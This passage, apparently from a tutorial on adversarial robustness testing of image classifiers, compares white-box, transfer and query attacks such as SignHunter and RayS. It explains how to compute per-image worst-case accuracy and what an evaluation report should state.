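The new attack's advantage disappeared once both had the same knowledge.

### When the weaker attacker does better

An attacker with the weights can run any attack that an attacker without them can run. So if the surrogate attack lowers accuracy more than the white-box attack does, the white-box attack was not the best available. The tester should use the lower accuracy as the new upper bound, then find out why the white-box attack was weaker.

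*Ensemble Adversarial Training* cites an early example of a weak white-box attack, in which Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network made slightly more errors on transferred images than on white-box ones. On the *MNIST Challenge* (2017) leaderboard, a single 100-step run of PGD with the margin loss, computed on the released weights, lowered accuracy to 93.04%, but AdvGAN had already lowered it to 92.76% without the weights. Fifty random starts lowered the white-box result to 89.71%, so the single run had missed adversarial examples.

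A white-box attack can also fool a classifier on more images than a weaker attack does and still miss some that the weaker attack finds. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack, 500 after a white-box attack, and 620 after a surrogate attack. If the surrogate attack succeeds on 30 of the 500 images that survived the white-box attack, only 470 survive both. The worst-case accuracy against a white-box attacker is then at most 47%, lower than the 50% measured with the white-box attack alone.

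| Attack | Images still correct | Robust accuracy | Error rate over all 1,000 | Success rate over the 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 90% | 10% | – |
| Surrogate | 620 | 62% | 38% | 31.1% |
| White-box | 500 | 50% | 50% | 44.4% |
| Better of the two for each image | 470 | 47% | 53% | 47.8% |

The last two columns measure different things, though papers call both a success rate. Under the white-box attack, the classifier gets 500 of 1,000 images wrong, or 50%, but it gets 100 of those wrong even without the attack. The attack turned 400 of the 900 correct answers into wrong ones, or 44.4%. If one paper reported the 50% and another the 44.4%, their results would seem to differ even though they were the same.

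Fenaux and Kerschbaum object that an error rate over all images rewards attacks on classifiers that were already poor. They propose a score instead:

score = (error rate under attack)² − (error rate without attack)².

In the example, the white-box attack alone scores 0.50² − 0.10² = 0.24. An attack that raised another classifier's error rate from 40% to 50% would score only 0.09, although the final error rate is the same. Equal increases can also get different scores. A rise from 40% to 80% scores 0.48, twice as much as a rise from 10% to 50%. Reporting the error rates before and after the attack gives readers the same information and avoids this problem.

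The calculation that produced 47% works for any number of attacks. Let c(a, i) be 1 if the classifier still gets image i right under attack a, and 0 if not. For N images,

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ c(a, i).

Carlini and colleagues recommend this over calculating the classifier's accuracy under each attack and taking the lowest, which gives 50% here. It also gives a way to rank two defences when each does better against a different attack, provided both face the same attacks and budget.

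The correction also changes how much the weights appear to help an attacker. The surrogate attacker's result stays at 62%, because this attacker can't run the white-box attack. The other attacker's result is now 47%, so the gap between them is 15 points instead of 12.

### Who may take the best of several attacks

A white-box attacker has a private copy of the target, so taking the best attack for each image is realistic. The attacker can try every candidate on the copy and send one that works. A transfer attacker can't test candidates on the target and must choose one before sending anything.

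Suppose a transfer attacker in the example above has two attacks. One fools the target on 280 of the 900 images and the other on 260, with 180 images in common, so at least one attack works on 360 images, or 40%. An attacker who uses the better attack on every image succeeds on 31.1%, and one who tosses a coin to choose an attack for each image expects 30%. A tester who reports 40% is assuming that the attacker knows which attack works on each image, which is feedback the test was supposed to withhold.

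The attacker may have a better option than using the same attack on every image. For example, a near-white-box attacker can try both candidates on spare copies and send the more promising one, or optimise a single change against several surrogates. The tester should then run the whole procedure and count only the image the attacker would send. If the attacker can send both candidates, the 40% is fair, but the report should say that it took two attempts per image.

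Deciding when to stop is a similar problem. A white-box attacker can stop as soon as the target misclassifies the image. Suya and colleagues found that transfer attacks fooled nearly all the surrogates almost at once, while their success against the target kept rising for much longer. MIDI-FGSM's success rate against the target rose from less than 20% to nearly 80% with more steps. But against an adversarially trained target, another attack's success peaked after about ten steps while the surrogate's loss kept growing. The attacker could not use either success or loss on the surrogate to decide when to stop.

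Software built for white-box tests can make transfer attacks look weak for the same reason. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences, most of which adjust the input or the network for each classification. One of them, SODEF, extends a robust network with a layer that solves a differential equation. Its designers had tested the defended network on images that they generated by running AutoAttack on the original network.

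By default, AutoAttack returns the unaltered image if it cannot fool the network it is attacking. The original network was robust, so most of the images sent to SODEF were unaltered. In the re-test, SODEF's accuracy on these images was 60.9%. It fell to 52.2% when SODEF was instead sent the altered images with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the original network. That is slightly lower than the original network's 53.9%, so the defence had not improved robustness.

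Croce and colleagues counted an attack on an image as successful if any of several transferred versions of the image fooled SODEF. This was fair because they assumed a white-box attacker, who could have checked every version privately. The same count would overstate the success of an attacker without the weights.

### Where query attackers fit

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks that don't use the target's weights along four dimensions:

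| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Interactive queries | no, yes |
| The target's answers | label only, scores for the top few classes, scores for all classes |
| Overlap between the attacker's data and the target's | none, partial, complete |
| Amount of data | too little to train a useful model, enough |

In the taxonomy, both a near-white-box attacker and the attacker in Carlini and Wagner's half-split test have no queries, complete overlap and enough data, because "complete overlap" includes separate data from the same source. The taxonomy also has no dimension for knowledge of the architecture or training method. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework, which covers the model, data, training and defence, can separate these attackers. They found that most of the transfer attacks they compared relied on the target's training procedure without stating this assumption.

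A near-white-box attacker knows how networks like the target behave, while a query attacker learns how the target itself behaves. Either attacker can do better, depending on the target, the number of queries and how detailed the answers are.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) provides a direct comparison. Its attack, SignHunter, tries to find the sign of the gradient at every pixel without calculating the gradient. It starts with a guess, flips all the signs, and keeps the flip if the target's loss does not fall. It then does the same for each half of the pixels, each quarter, and so on.

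On the two-feature classifier, with the malicious input (0.6, 0.7) and a budget of 0.2, the search takes four queries:

| Signs tried | Input sent | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.7 | starting guess |
| −, − | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.3 | keep |
| +, − | (0.8, 0.5) | 1.1 | undo |
| −, + | (0.4, 0.9) | −0.1 | keep |

The last input is the one FGSM found using the weights.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran SignHunter on both challenge networks after the release but used only the networks' outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image. SignHunter reduced accuracy on the *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017) network to 47.16%, compared with 63.39% for the best transfer attack and 44.71% for the best white-box attack at the time. On the MNIST network, it reduced accuracy to 91.47%, which was only 1.3 points below the best transfer attack's result and 2.9 points above the best white-box attack's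 result.

The choice of query attack also made a big difference. In Croce and Hein's tests, which allowed the same number of queries, the Square Attack did better than SignHunter on MNIST but left 53.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, possibly on a different copy of the network. Testing with a single query attack is therefore a poor way to measure how much query access helps an attacker.

The advantage of queries was even larger against an ImageNet network that used ensemble adversarial training, a defence aimed at transfer attacks. Its error rate was about 27% without an attack, and the strongest of several transfer attacks raised it to 33.4%. SignHunter raised it to 40.61% after 20 queries and 90.75% after 1,000. An owner who had tested only transfer attacks would have missed most of the increase in errors that an attacker could cause by querying a public service that returns scores.

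Queries can also be much less useful than this. The owner may limit their number or return only labels, and someone sending malware to a stranger's computer may get no answer. An attacker who has both the training recipe and queries can do everything the near-white-box attacker and the query attacker can, and so should be able to do at least as well as either.

The rule about weaker attackers also applies among query attackers. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to a target that reveals its top label and that label's score. The adapted attack beat the previous best attack for this setting, but mostly did worse than an attack that uses only the label. An attacker who sees the score can ignore it, so this result shows a weakness in the adapted attack, not that hiding the score would help attackers.

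### Whether worst-case figures are useful to an owner

In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) argue that worst-case results "may be uninteresting for real deployments". Many companies offer a classifier as an online service and reveal only its answers. If two classifiers have the same worst-case accuracy, Alfarra and colleagues would choose the one that does better against attackers who don't have the weights.

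Alfarra and colleagues' own defence illustrates the argument. It changes each image before classifying it, to make the network more confident in whatever class it already predicts. This almost never changes the prediction, so, as they acknowledge, any altered image that fools the original network also fools the defended one. The defence therefore can't improve the worst case, but it can mislead an attacker who relies on the network's scores. With an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under the Square Attack from 66.2% to 80.7%.

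Croce and colleagues then attacked the same kind of defended network with RayS, which uses only labels. After 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. Adversarial images prepared on the original network lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both versions. The query attacker in the 80.7% test could have ignored the scores and run RayS, so the defence did not make the network more robust even against the attackers it was meant to stop. The defence also made each classification take about eight times as long.

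This failure doesn't refute the tie-breaking rule. If the worst-case accuracies really are equal, a classifier that does better against weaker attackers is at least as good against the strongest one. But tests with weaker attackers can overestimate robustness, just as white-box tests can. Applying the rule therefore requires the best available attack for each kind of attacker, including attacks that ignore some of what the attacker knows.

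The harder decision comes when the results conflict. On Mini-ImageNet, MAPE did better than adversarial training against the near-white-box attacker but much worse against the white-box one. Suppose the owner expects every attacker to have the training recipe and gives the weights a probability p of leaking. MAPE has the higher expected accuracy under attack if

54.42(1 − p) + 0.11p > 29.22(1 − p) + 15.42p,

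which holds when p is below 62%.

That threshold depends on upper bounds, one of which may be loose. If an attack on several copies lowered MAPE's near-white-box accuracy to 40% and left the other figures unchanged, the break-even probability would fall to 41%. An average may also be the wrong basis for the decision, since an owner who could not survive a near-total failure should give more weight to the 0.11%.

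The case for white-box testing is strongest when nobody can estimate p or predict what future attackers will have. Owners who know their attackers well can learn more from a realistic test, but they should keep the white-box result as a measure of what they would lose if they were wrong about those attackers.

### What to report

A report should state the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows about the architecture, weights, training data, training method and defence. The label "black-box" does not specify which of these the attacker knows. For a surrogate attack, readers also need the number of surrogates, how each was trained and whether it included the defence. For a query attack, they need the number of queries and the form of the classifier's answers.

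Readers can't interpret a result without knowing the classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs. For several attacks, Fenaux and Kerschbaum had to take this figure from other papers because the original papers did not give it. Carlini and colleagues ask anyone testing a detector to show how accuracy on unaltered inputs changes with the rejection threshold. They also recommend plotting results over a range of attack budgets, up to one at which the attack always succeeds. An attack with no limit on distortion should succeed 100% of the time, so the report should give the distortion it needed.

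Testers should report each attack's settings, including the number of steps, and how they chose them. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully adapted attacks to a long one of near-duplicates. They also ask researchers to release their code and the exact network they tested, because a retrained version may give different results. When comparing a new defence with an old one, researchers should use the lowest accuracy anyone has found for the old defence, even if its designers reported a higher one.

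Reporting results for each image lets others combine attacks later. In the invented example, the report would show that the classifier got 900 of 1,000 images right without an attack, 620 after one surrogate attack with one attempt per image, and 470 after the better of two attacks chosen with the weights. It would also give the budget, describe how the surrogate differed from the target, and list the 30 images on which only the surrogate attack succeeded.
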